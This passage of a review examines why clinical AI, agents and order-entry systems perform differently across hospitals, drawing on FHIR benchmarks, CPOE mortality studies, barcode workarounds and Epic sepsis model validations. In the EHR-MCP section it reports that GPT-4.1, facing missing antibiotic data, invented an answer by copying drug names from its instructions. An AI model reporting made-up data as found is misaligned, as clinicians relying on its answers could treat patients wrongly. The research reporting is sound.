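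*PatientFlowSynth* (Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues, November 2026) separated the two kinds of empty answer. The researchers built charts for 225 synthetic patients and asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, questions such as whether a patient received a vaccine during the last completed visit. The model had to label each claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking sufficient evidence. The version of FHIR they used marks a completed visit as "finished", and "completed" is not a valid value. The researchers told the model this in half of the runs.

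This one sentence of guidance raised strict success, which requires the right labels, exactly the right citations and, where needed, proof of a complete search, from 40.7% to 51.3%. However, among the cases where the right label was "insufficient evidence", agreement fell from 49.2% to 29.3%. Without the guidance, the model could search for "completed" visits, find none, and reply that the evidence was insufficient, which was sometimes right even though it hadn't looked at the relevant records. Once it could find the visit, it often misinterpreted what was there. Cuturrufo and colleagues saw both changes again with 48 new patients and two models, though in further comparisons the benefit of the guidance depended on the model.

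The status field matters for potassium too. Staff have withdrawn any result marked "entered in error", so an agent should neither treat it nor count it as a normal test. A MedicationRequest for potassium does not establish that the patient received it, and an agent that assumed so could withhold a dose the patient still needed. An agent that looked only for doses already given could miss a pending order and place a second one. Real records may also lack the status field. When Cuturrufo and colleagues extended their test to 74 MIMIC patients, they had to leave out questions about diagnoses because the records lacked the status their rules required.

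### Do models that read words need the codes?

Older predictive models cannot use codes that were not in their training data, so teams doing research across hospitals have converted records into a shared format and vocabulary, most commonly OMOP. Hur, Kwak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* that this conversion requires clinicians, data managers and database engineers, and can introduce errors or lose information. The alternative is to give the model a written description of each event instead of its code.

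*PORTER* (Guo, Vettese and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using records from 2.1 million patients at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The conventional model had a fixed vocabulary, a list of events in which each entry combined, for example, a test with a range of values. The PORTER model instead passed each event's description through a text encoder, a program that turns words into numbers so that similar meanings get similar numbers. The researchers measured both models by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a patient who later has the outcome above one who does not. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

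One test kept the same Toronto patients and changed only the names of the events, from OMOP's terms to the hospital's own. The two sets of names shared only two descriptions. The conventional model could not run. PORTER scored 0.848, or 97.1% of the 0.873 scored by a model trained on the hospital's own names. Replacing the text encoder with random numbers lowered PORTER's score to 0.780, so it was evidently using the meaning of the words.

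The move to MIMIC was a harder test, since it also changed the patients from children to adults. The fixed vocabulary dropped 69% of MIMIC's events, even though both hospitals' data were already in OMOP terms. These were the mean scores across 36 prediction tasks:

| Model | AUROC on MIMIC |
|---|---|
| Fixed vocabulary, trained in Toronto | 0.810 |
| PORTER, trained in Toronto | 0.823 |
| Fixed vocabulary, trained on MIMIC | 0.848 |

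Describing events in words closed about a third of the gap. Some of the rest presumably comes from differences between the patients, which a later section covers.

The model could lose 69% of the events and still score 0.810, probably because the events carry overlapping information. A very sick patient has many abnormal results, and the model can detect the illness from those that remain. An agent looking for the latest potassium result needs that particular result, and the others can't replace it. Prediction scores are therefore a poor guide to how often a lookup will fail.

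PORTER also needed a special way to handle numbers. It converted each laboratory value into a position within the hospital's normal range, with 0 at the lower limit and 1 at the upper. With a range of 3.5 to 5.0, a potassium of 3.3 becomes:

(3.3 − 3.5) ÷ (5.0 − 3.5) = −0.13

The unit cancels out, which would also deal with the creatinine problem as long as the hospital stores its normal ranges. Writing the values, units and ranges out as text instead gave a score of 0.801 on MIMIC, no better than the 0.804 without the numbers.

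Representing records as text also makes it possible to pool records in different languages. Hur and colleagues converted seven datasets from the United States, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Austria into text, without matching codes by hand, and trained one model on all of them. Translating the Dutch and German terms into English word by word gave more reliable results than using a multilingual model. The pooled model also did better than models trained on single datasets, but it had seen data from all seven, so this result does not show how well it would do on an eighth.

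### Notes written in another hospital's style

Much of a record is free text, which has no codes to map but varies with local writing habits. Three recent studies moved text models between hospitals.

Lang1, a language model trained partly on notes from NYU Langone Health in New York, had the smallest loss. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could predict from a discharge note whether a patient would be back in hospital within 30 days. On MIMIC patients, Lang1 fine-tuned on New York examples came within 1.2 AUROC points of Lang1 fine-tuned on MIMIC. Llama 3.2, a general-purpose model of similar size, did 2.5 points better on MIMIC patients when fine-tuned on the New York examples than when fine-tuned on MIMIC, probably because there were more New York examples. For this task, plenty of data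 from elsewhere could make up for a lack of local data.

Deng, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models*, trained a model on German-language records from a sleep clinic in Bern to recognise six conditions, including diabetes and high blood pressure, then ran it unchanged on 250 English discharge summaries from MIMIC. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.88, a modest drop given the change of country, language and type of patient. Macro-F1 combines the share of a model's findings that are right with the share of true cases it finds, averaged over the conditions. Most of the drop came from missed cases. Doctors in Bern often group a patient's risk factors in one section, and the model may have come to rely on that. The comparison is rough, because physicians labelled the Bern records while the MIMIC labels came from billing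 codes, so some of the "missed" conditions may never have been in the text.

The third study, *Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild* (Pradeepkumar, Chen and Sun, 2026), tested a model that writes reports on EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The researchers trained the model at one Boston hospital, Brigham and Women's, and tested it at another, Massachusetts General, against a version trained there. The Brigham model scored 0.359 for overlap in wording with the doctors' reports (ROUGE-1) and 0.802 for similarity in meaning (BERTScore), while the local version scored 0.557 and 0.870. They concluded that the model kept much of the content but did not match the second hospital's reporting style.

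The loss of style is clear, but BERTScore is weak evidence that the content survived, because any text that resembles an EEG report scores fairly high. On Massachusetts General's reports, a general language model that received the patient's history but no EEG scored 0.798, almost the same as the transferred model. A neurologist would have to read the transferred model's reports to establish how many of the findings were right.

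Models that read words have removed much of the work of moving a prediction system, because they can use events that a fixed vocabulary would drop. They have helped less with lookups. *FHIRPath-QA* (2026), a test of questions about patient records, found that models that fetched records first did better when a question used clinicians' terms than when it used patients' wording. This suggests that the models were partly matching words, and they would have no word to match in a record that lists potassium as "K". (No model in the test scored above 42%, but all were small models that are now out of date.) Failed lookups are also harder to notice than dropped events, because an agent's empty search doesn't show what it missed, while Guo and colleagues could count the events their fixed vocabulary dropped.

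### An agent on a working hospital's data

In *EHR-MCP* (2025), Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues connected GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model since superseded, to data from Keio University Hospital in Tokyo. They gave it six tasks from the hospital's infection control team, on eight past patients, and ran each task ten times. The model was always right about body weight, current antibiotics and the species of bacteria in blood cultures. For white blood cell counts, it was right every time for seven patients and in five of ten runs for the eighth. It had the most trouble counting the days on which a patient received the antibiotic vancomycin after blood cultures became negative, and got some patients wrong in all ten runs.

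The near-perfect results on simple tasks were due in large part to five tools written by the hospital's own programmers. One, for example, returns a given patient's laboratory results between two dates. The programmers had built the local table names and codes into the tools, so GPT-4.1 only had to choose a tool and supply its inputs, and it never chose the wrong one. Another hospital would have to write its own versions of the tools, and Masayoshi and colleagues had not yet tried this elsewhere.

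The errors came from how the model filled in the tool's inputs and how it interpreted the results. To find the white cell count closest to the start of treatment, the model had to choose a range of dates. Sometimes it chose a range so wide that the results exceeded the tool's limit on the number of records. At other times it searched only the day treatment started and missed a relevant result from a nearby date. An agent looking for the latest potassium result would also have to choose a date range.

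Other gaps were built into the system. The antibiotics tool could return only drugs on a fixed list. The agent also worked from a copy of the record that the hospital refreshed every 24 hours. The delay did no harm in a study of past patients, but it would matter in Groningen's intensive care units, where staff measured potassium about six times a day. Just before a refresh, a copy like Keio's would lack about six results, and the "latest" potassium would be about a day old.

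The model didn't always report missing data as missing. In one case where the antibiotic data were unavailable, it answered that the patient was on ceftriaxone and vancomycin, copying both drug names from the example in its instructions. The researchers had selected all eight patients for having received vancomycin, so the answer would have looked plausible.

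## How do staffing, authority and equipment change what an automated action does?

In MedAgentBench, an agent completes a potassium task by finding the right result, applying the right rule and sending a correct order. On a ward, someone with the authority to act on the order still has to see it, fetch the drug and give it. In the 2000s, many hospitals replaced paper with computerised order entry, in which doctors enter orders for drugs and tests directly into the record system, and found out how much can go wrong between the order and the patient.

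### One vendor's system in three children's hospitals

Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh introduced order entry throughout the hospital over six days in October 2002, hoping to reduce errors and deaths. *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) studied children transferred there from other hospitals, of whom 39 of 1,394 died before the change and 36 of 548 died after it. After the researchers adjusted for other factors that affect a child's risk of dying, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high as before, with a confidence interval from 1.94 to 5.55.

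Seattle Children's Hospital made the same change about a year later. *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) found no rise in deaths in its intensive care unit, and a small fall that could easily have been chance. Lucile Packard Children's Hospital, at Stanford, followed in November 2007. Christopher Longhurst and colleagues estimated that deaths across the hospital then fell by 20%, or 36 fewer deaths over 18 months, according to the hospital's *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010). The confidence interval ran from 0.8% to 40%, so it only just excluded no change.

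The table gives the death rates before any adjustment.

| Hospital | Patients counted | Time before and after | Death rate before | Death rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | Children transferred from other hospitals | 13 months, 5 months | 2.80% | 6.57% |
| Seattle | All children in intensive care | 13 months, 13 months | 4.22% | 3.46% |
| Stanford | All inpatients except obstetric patients | Nearly 7 years, 18 months | 1.01% | 0.72% |

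All three hospitals bought their system from Cerner, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013), an interview with Longhurst, who was in charge of clinical computing at the Stanford hospital. But they did not all use it in the same form. Longhurst said the Stanford hospital had customised Cerner's core product "a tremendous amount."

### How a correct order could arrive late

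Before October 2002, doctors could write orders for a child in shock while the ambulance was still on its way to Pittsburgh. After that, they had to wait until the child had arrived and been registered in the system.

Typing the orders was also slow. Joseph Carcillo, one of the study's authors, said in Relias Media's *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* that the system was designed for general wards, and that ordering for a child entering intensive care might take 10 to 20 clicks. In *Lessons From "Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation"*, Sittig, Ash and colleagues (2006) argued that organisation and workflow, as well as the technology, had contributed to the problems. They put each order at one to two minutes, so ten orders would have kept a doctor at the screen for 10 to 20 minutes. Order sets would have shortened this, but Pittsburgh had no working ones at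 launch.

A nurse then had to activate each order and the pharmacy had to process it before the drug was available, according to The Hospitalist's *CODE PINK* (2006), a close reading of the study. Previously, a nurse at the bedside could take an urgent drug from an automated cabinet and prepare it at once, but the hospital had moved all drugs to the central pharmacy, including those that keep up a failing patient's blood pressure. Carcillo said the doctor couldn't add another order while a pharmacist was working on one. At busy times the wireless network slowed order entry further, and the computers sometimes froze.

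All of this can happen without a wrong order, because a child in shock can die while waiting for a correctly ordered drug. An earlier study at the same hospital had found that harm from drugs fell after the change, so the system may well have been doing what the hospital bought it to do. Order entry generally reduces mistakes. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, a pooled analysis of studies in hospitals treating adults, found about half as many medication errors with it as with paper.

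Before launching the same system, Seattle's leaders worked with Pittsburgh's to find out what had gone wrong there. Del Beccaro and colleagues report that this collaboration led to standard order sets to save time, a way to obtain emergency drugs outside the system, and an emphasis on face-to-face talk between doctors and nurses. At Stanford, the time from ordering an urgent drug to giving it fell by about 20%. Longhurst suggested that faster treatment was one reason for the fall in deaths, just as slower treatment may have caused the rise in Pittsburgh.

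### What before-and-after studies cannot separate

Each of these studies compares a hospital with its own past, so the effect of the software is mixed up with the effects of everything else that changed around the same time. Stanford also adjusted its intensive care staffing, set up rapid response teams and started a training programme for new nurses. Longhurst said the result was a correlation. The Pittsburgh hospital changed where it kept its drugs when it changed how doctors ordered them, and we can't tell from the death rates which change mattered more.

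The five months after Pittsburgh's launch ran from autumn to early spring, when children's illnesses differ from those in summer. Han and colleagues compared matching five-month periods to see whether the season explained the rise in mortality, and the rise remained. They could not check how long it would last. Longhurst later said that the entire rise came from the first three months, which would fit a staff still learning the system. Fierce Healthcare's *SPOTLIGHT* quotes Eugene Wiener, a doctor at Pittsburgh, as saying, "I don't believe a single patient died because of this."

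The Pittsburgh and Seattle studies also included different groups of children. *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* (Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues, 2006), a discussion by seven experts, called the two studies "almost non-comparable" for this and other reasons. The closest match to Pittsburgh's patients is the 284 transferred children in Seattle's intensive care unit, whose death rate fell from 9.6% before the change to 6.29% after it. Those percentages imply 12 deaths among 125 children before and 10 among 159 after. These are too few deaths to establish a benefit, but they make a threefold rise in the odds of death, like Pittsburgh's, unlikely.

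*Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system on the outcome* (Al-Dorzi, Tamim and colleagues, 2011) compared 1,638 patients before order entry with 898 after it in an adult intensive care unit in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, that used another vendor's system. The adjusted odds of dying in the unit were 0.98 times the earlier level, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 1.3. The unit had spent a year converting its paper order sets, some of which already worked well, and it didn't change how it registered patients. It also had one nurse per patient and a specialist on site at all hours. Any of these could have protected patients from the delays reported in Pittsburgh. They could also explain why order entry brought no benefit, since the paper system was already good.

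No one knows how many children, if any, the Pittsburgh system harmed. The evidence better supports the more modest conclusion that a hospital can't expect another hospital's results just because it buys the same software. In further support of this, Longhurst cited a test of order entry systems at more than 60 hospitals. The systems varied greatly in how well they caught medication errors, and systems from several vendors were among the best performers.

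### When the record and the bedside disagree

An order in the record does not prove that the patient received the drug. In *Impact of Computerized Order Entry to Pharmacy Interface on Order-Infusion Pump Discrepancies*, Russell, Triscari and colleagues (2015) compared orders with bedside pump settings in a 72-bed children's intensive care unit. They made 455 observations after the hospital connected its order entry system to its pharmacy system, and compared the results with those of a study done before the connection. Drugs running without an order had become rarer, but orders with no matching infusion had become more common, and the overall rate of mismatches for drugs had not changed.

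Drugs running without an order are a particular risk when an agent manages potassium, because the agent could add a second dose to one that isn't in the record.

Hospitals use barcodes to close this gap. Before giving a drug, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's label, and the computer checks that they match the order. Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Medication Errors Occurring with the Use of Bar-Code Administration Technology* (2008) cites studies in which scanning reduced medication errors by 65% to 86%. This benefit depends on the nurse scanning the right wristband and label.

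*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) draws on observation of staff, interviews and logs of overridden alerts. It identifies 15 kinds of workaround, such as not scanning the patient, not scanning the drug or not reading an alert, and 31 kinds of cause. For example, some drugs and patients had no barcode, some labels covered the code, and a nurse might have to wake a patient at night to scan the wristband before giving an intravenous drug. Most of the workarounds came from a procedure that didn't suit the work, so the paper recommends making the official procedure easier to follow than to avoid.

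Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes a nurse who found a smudged label on a drug, copied the label from the order entry system and used the copy. The copy would always match the order, whatever was in the package. An agent reading the record could not distinguish this from a proper check.

Timmermans and Berg argue that local adjustment keeps a standard workable, but it can also remove a safety check. Skipping a medication scan lets a sleeping patient rest and usually does no harm, but if someone has picked up the wrong drug, the mistake could then go unnoticed. An agent trained on what the staff did could learn to skip the scan too.

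### An eye test that needed a dark room

An automated test can also depend on the room where staff use it. Google developed a deep learning system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. Thailand has about 1,500 eye doctors, including 200 retinal specialists, so nurses in local clinics photograph patients' eyes and normally send the images to an eye doctor for review. In an earlier test on Thai patients' photographs, the system missed far fewer cases than human graders but raised slightly more false alarms.

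Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed the system and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. Most clinics had no room that staff could darken. Patients' pupils stay small in bright light, which makes it harder to take a good photograph. The system did not grade images below a set quality, and it rejected about a fifth of the first 1,838. Nurses had always worked with poor lighting, but a person could often read images that the system rejected.

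The study's rule was to refer patients with ungradable images to a specialist, which was sensible because a blurred photograph can hide disease. This was a small burden where the specialist was nearby, but for patients who lived far away it could mean a long journey and a day without work, sometimes when the nurse had seen no sign of disease. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study for this reason. The burden of the same rule therefore varied by clinic, and at some clinics the rule reduced the number of people who had the test.

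The system's accuracy seems to have been less of a problem than its fit with the clinics. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later study in Thailand's national screening programme, compared the system with retina specialists who reviewed the same patients. Of the people the system flagged, 79.2% had disease that needed referral, against 75.6% of those the specialists flagged. Of the people it cleared, 95.5% did not have such disease, against 92.4% of those the specialists cleared. The study still concluded that anyone using the system on a large scale must take workflows and local conditions into account.

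### Who can act on an agent's order at 3 a.m.?

These conditions also affect AI agents. Suppose a ward patient's potassium comes back at 2.9 mmol/L at 3 a.m. and an agent drafts a correct order within a minute. If a standing order lets the nurse start treatment, it may begin straight away. Otherwise a doctor must approve the draft, and the doctor may be busy with an emergency on another floor. If the hospital gives intravenous potassium only through a central line, as the London intensive care unit does, and the patient has none, someone must first insert one. The agent's draft is the same in every case, but the patient may get potassium within minutes or only after hours.

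Escalation has the same weakness. In Riyadh, the intensive care specialist who receives a message at night is already in the unit. An earlier study there, which Al-Dorzi and colleagues cite, found that patients admitted on weeknights and weekends fared as well as those admitted on weekdays. A trial in such a unit could make an agent's night-time escalations look very effective, but it would provide little information about a hospital where the specialist is asleep at home, or where one nurse looks after many patients and sees the message an hour late. To find out how well escalation works there, the hospital would have to measure the time to treatment, as Stanford did for urgent drugs, because the time until the agent sent its message would be almost the same everywhere.

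Authority to use an order set can depend on a clinician's role or hospital. Northwestern Medicine's *Epic Inpatient Order Set Inventory* lists one set as only for interventional cardiology fellows, to use with patients who have just had a heart valve replaced through a catheter. It lists a chest pain set only for certain hospitals in the group. If an agent worked with the permissions of whoever asked for help, it could complete a task for one doctor and fail at the same task for a colleague.

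At HealthONE, an American hospital group, registered nurses cannot pause and resume an order. They must discontinue it and enter a new one. An agent that learned to pause potassium while waiting for a kidney test would need a different method when working for a nurse there. It would also have to recognise that a discontinued order followed by a new one may be a single interrupted treatment.

Other staff can cancel an order after the agent has placed it. HealthONE's *CPOE updates* tells doctors that the pharmacy will automatically discontinue orders from the electrolyte set if creatinine is below 1.5, "since that is the criteria for utilizing the order set." This is almost certainly backwards. If a creatinine below 1.5 is the condition for using the set, as it is in Houston Methodist's outpatient protocol, the pharmacy should cancel orders for patients at 1.5 or above. Pharmacists would presumably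 understand what the notice meant, but an agent that followed it word for word would cancel potassium for the eligible patients and continue it for those with poor kidney function.

Default settings also reflect the authority of whoever set them. A doctor interviewed for *Patterns and Perceptions of Standard Order Set Use Among Physicians* described order sets that followed the local health district's dosing guideline, which set a lower threshold than the state's. Unless the doctor overrode the default, the patient got the local dose. An agent that instead applied the state guideline from its own knowledge would be overruling the district. The hospital would need to decide which guideline the agent should follow before it placed any orders.

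An agent that works through the record system stops when that system does. Houston Methodist's *Downtime Order Sets* lists the order sets staff can use during an outage, including the one for replacing electrolytes on general wards. This backup works only if enough people on the ward still know how to replace potassium without the agent, which is a reason to be careful about cutting staff or training once an agent has taken over the routine cases.

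### A hospital where cloud models cannot run

Equipment can determine which agents a hospital can use. Many Japanese hospitals keep their record systems on closed internal networks. At Hokkaido University Hospital, staff must process patient data inside the network, which rules out any model that runs on an outside company's servers. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes the agent platform that Enda, Saito and colleagues built within these limits. The platform has run on the hospital's network since September 14, 2026.

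The team needed a model whose developer had released its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that the hospital could run its own copy. The model also had to fit on one server whose eight graphics processors had 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total. The team compared three models, all from Chinese developers, and chose Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI had released in April 2026. It was the only one of the three that could read images, and the team wanted the agent to handle scanned forms, faxes and photographs. Kimi K2.6 scored 480 out of 500 on Japan's 2026 medical licensing examination.

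If another hospital had built its agent on a cloud-only model, moving the agent to Hokkaido would mean replacing the model. The instructions and tools could stay the same, but the other hospital's test results would no longer apply to Hokkaido's agent.

Enda and colleagues wrote 180 questions about documents such as hospital manuals, treatment guidelines and the national fee schedule. Kimi K2.6's medical knowledge was of little use without the documents, and it answered only 10.7% correctly. It reached 81.3% when given the ten best passages from a single search, and 97.2% when it could search repeatedly, read the results and run code. Most of the last improvement came from questions that required filtering or counting, where the score rose from 16.7% to 87.8%. The developers wrote the questions, so the agent might do less well on questions from staff. Still, the scores are strong evidence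 that a hospital can have a capable agent without sending data outside.

The server also limits how many people can use the agent at once and how much the agent can read. It handles up to 16 simultaneous requests, which share a working memory of about 695,000 tokens, or an average of about 43,000 each when all 16 are running. The average patient record in FHIR-AgentBench was about 3 million tokens. An agent at Hokkaido could not read such a record in full, even with the whole server to itself. It would have to search for what it needed, which would expose it to the missing codes and misplaced data described in the previous section. Demand may also peak at certain times, as electrolyte orders did around shift changes in the American intensive care data. A shared server could then slow down, as Pittsburgh's wireless network did when the most people needed it.

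The platform does not yet connect to patients' records, though the team is building that connection, so staff have to export files and give them to the agent. If the hospital's manuals include a rule for low potassium, the agent can find it and calculate the dose for a level of 3.3, but only after someone has noticed that result.

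## How do different patients change the results of the same system?

Even if two hospitals had the same protocol, record codes, staffing and equipment, the same system could do well at one and badly at the other because their patients differ. Much of the evidence comes from models that warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs.

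### Three ways in which patients differ

The simplest difference is in who the patients are, including how old they are. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested a sepsis model at three Boston-area hospitals, counting a score of 25 out of 100 as an alert. Among hospital stays without sepsis, the model gave a false alert in 0.8% of stays for patients under 34, 8.9% for those aged 34 to 69, and 32.2% for those over 69. A hospital with older patients would therefore get more false alerts, even if the model did as well in each age group as it did in Boston. For 1,000 patients without sepsis, all aged 34 or over, the model would give about 147 false alerts if a quarter of them were over 69, and about 264 if three quarters were.

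Hospitals also differ in how common a condition is. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found sepsis in 2.2% of visits and stays at a hospital in Cleveland and 7.1% at one in Portland, Oregon. When a condition is rarer, a larger share of alerts are false.

The same sign can mean different things in different patients. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compares nine services within one hospital. White blood cell counts and creatinine, which staff routinely use to identify sepsis, did not separate patients with sepsis from the others in some services. Lactate was the only sign linked to sepsis in all nine. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the variables had a statistically significant link to sepsis, against 37.7% in intensive care.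 Some of this gap could reflect smaller numbers of patients, which make a real link harder to detect. There are also medical reasons to expect a gap. White cell counts often rise after major surgery without any infection, and many people in intensive care have failing kidneys for reasons other than sepsis.

### How many alerts are false?

A system's sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Suppose both are 80%, and two hospitals each run the system on 1,000 patients.

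| | 10% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 20 |
| True alerts | 80 | 16 |
| Patients without the condition | 900 | 980 |
| False alerts | 180 | 196 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 80 ÷ 260 = 31% | 16 ÷ 212 = 7.5% |
| Alerts per case found | 3.3 | 13 |

The second hospital would get about as many false alerts as the first, but far fewer true ones. Its nurses would have to check four times as many patients for each case they found, and might reasonably start to ignore the system.

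With these figures, an alert is four times as likely in a patient who has the condition (80%) as in one who doesn't (20%), so it multiplies the odds of having the condition by four. At the first hospital, the odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of 31%. At the second, they rise from 1:49 to 4:49, or 7.5%. The alert is equally strong evidence at both hospitals, but patients at the second start with a much lower risk. For 31% of alerts at the second hospital to be true at the same sensitivity, the system would need a specificity of about 96% there.

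This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one hospital to the next. The Boston results show that they may not. Only 13.7% of alerts for patients over 69 were correct, compared with 22.9% for those under 34, even though sepsis was ten times as common in the older group (7.0% against 0.7%). Higher prevalence makes alerts more reliable if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but specificity was much lower in the older patients.

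### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

A model can rank patients correctly by risk and still get the size of the risk wrong. Discrimination is the ability to rank patients who have or will develop a condition above those who don't and won't. It is what AUROC measures, the metric used earlier for models that predict from hospital records. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk will have or develop the condition.

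Suppose a model correctly sorts one hospital's patients into groups with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%. At another hospital, the same groups have true risks of 5%, 10% and 20%. The model still ranks the groups correctly, but its risk estimates are twice as high as they should be. If the protocol calls for treatment at a risk of 15% or more, staff at the second hospital will treat the middle group, whose true risk is 10%. A model can also be well calibrated overall but useless for deciding whom to treat, as it would be if it gave every patient the hospital's average risk.

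Calibration is usually easier to repair than ranking. With enough local results, a hospital can rescale the predictions so that, for example, "20%" becomes "10%". Rescaling doesn't change the order of the patients, so it can't fix a poor ranking.

A good AUROC is therefore not enough to choose an alert threshold. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, point out that the share of alerts that are correct depends on how common sepsis is, but AUROC does not. They also note that a score of 60 from the model they tested did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

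### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes from data in the record. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, based on three sites. In 2021, Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 hospital stays, in which the AUROC was 0.63. In that test, with the alert set at a score of 6, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were true (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*).

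Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise. Dutta and colleagues ran the newer version of the model on 198,494 hospital visits and stays, then tested the same scores against three definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under a definition based on US hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the one most common in research, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. Two hospitals using different definitions could therefore publish quite different results for a model that worked equally well at both.

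In 2023 Lyons and colleagues compared the first version of the Epic sepsis model at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters. The AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. Different definitions of sepsis can't explain this variation, because the study used the same definition throughout. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

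The figures for each hospital, which Patel and colleagues obtained from the researchers, make the link with sepsis rates look less firm. The two hospitals with the most sepsis, about 12% each, had the lowest scores, 0.54 and 0.56. The other seven showed little pattern. One with a sepsis rate of 8.2% scored 0.70, while another with a rate of 6.5% scored 0.60. With only nine hospitals, it is also hard to separate the effects of cancer and other illnesses.

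The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish in sicker patients, who have abnormal results whether or not they have sepsis. That is a likelier explanation for the lower AUROC than the higher rate of sepsis, which does not lower it by itself. Dutta and colleagues found a similar pattern among emergency patients. The AUROC was 0.74 in the group that triage staff rated as needing immediate care, where 18.2% had sepsis, and 0.88 two levels down, where 1.8% did.

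The first version also used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic usually suspects an infection, so the prescription's value as an early warning depends on how soon doctors at that hospital prescribe. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied two county emergency departments in Houston. Among patients who had both sepsis and an alert, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun. Ostermayer and colleagues thought that differences between Houston's mostly Hispanic and Black patients and the patients whose data were used to build the model had probably affected its accuracy. This is a guess, because they did not report accuracy for each group.

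Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method and lets a health system tune the model on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each tuned it. For each system, they found the score cutoff that caught 60% of sepsis cases. The sepsis rates in the table are a little lower than those given earlier because the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before the model could give a reliable score.

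| Health system | Sepsis rate | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | Score that caught 60% of cases | AUROC | Alerts that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 38.9% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 44.2% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 71.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 60.3% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

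The second version did better than the first at all four sites, where the first had scored between 0.65 and 0.84. But even after local tuning, scores were not interchangeable between sites. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases at Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had many more false alerts at Michigan's threshold of 14.

MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a smaller share of true alerts than Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. If MetroHealth had had Oregon's sepsis rate and kept its own sensitivity (60%) and specificity (96%), about half of its alerts would have been true. A hospital manager who compared only the share of true alerts would have wrongly concluded that the model was better at recognising sepsis in Oregon.

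Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting infections that begin outside the hospital, which would explain the higher scores where more cases began in the emergency department. Dutta and colleagues' results from Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, fit this explanation. For predicting sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. These gaps within one organisation are about as large as those between the four health systems, so a single figure for a hospital can hide large differences between its departments.

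Some of the differences came from the hospitals rather than their patients. The model cannot give reliable scores in the first hour without a complete blood count, a common blood test. Among patients with sepsis, 9.8% at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan met the criteria for it within an hour and before that result was available. With faster laboratory results, the same model could reliably score some of these patients.

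Results also depend on how researchers count alerts. Tuttle and colleagues tested the second version without local tuning. When they used each patient's highest score, 14.5% of alerts were true and the AUROC was 0.86. When they checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each hourly prediction, about 4% of alerts were true and the AUROC was 0.62. The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse would experience, though many hospitals would silence repeated alerts for the same patient.

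Epic reported that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, compared with 95 using the second.

### Scans of older patients

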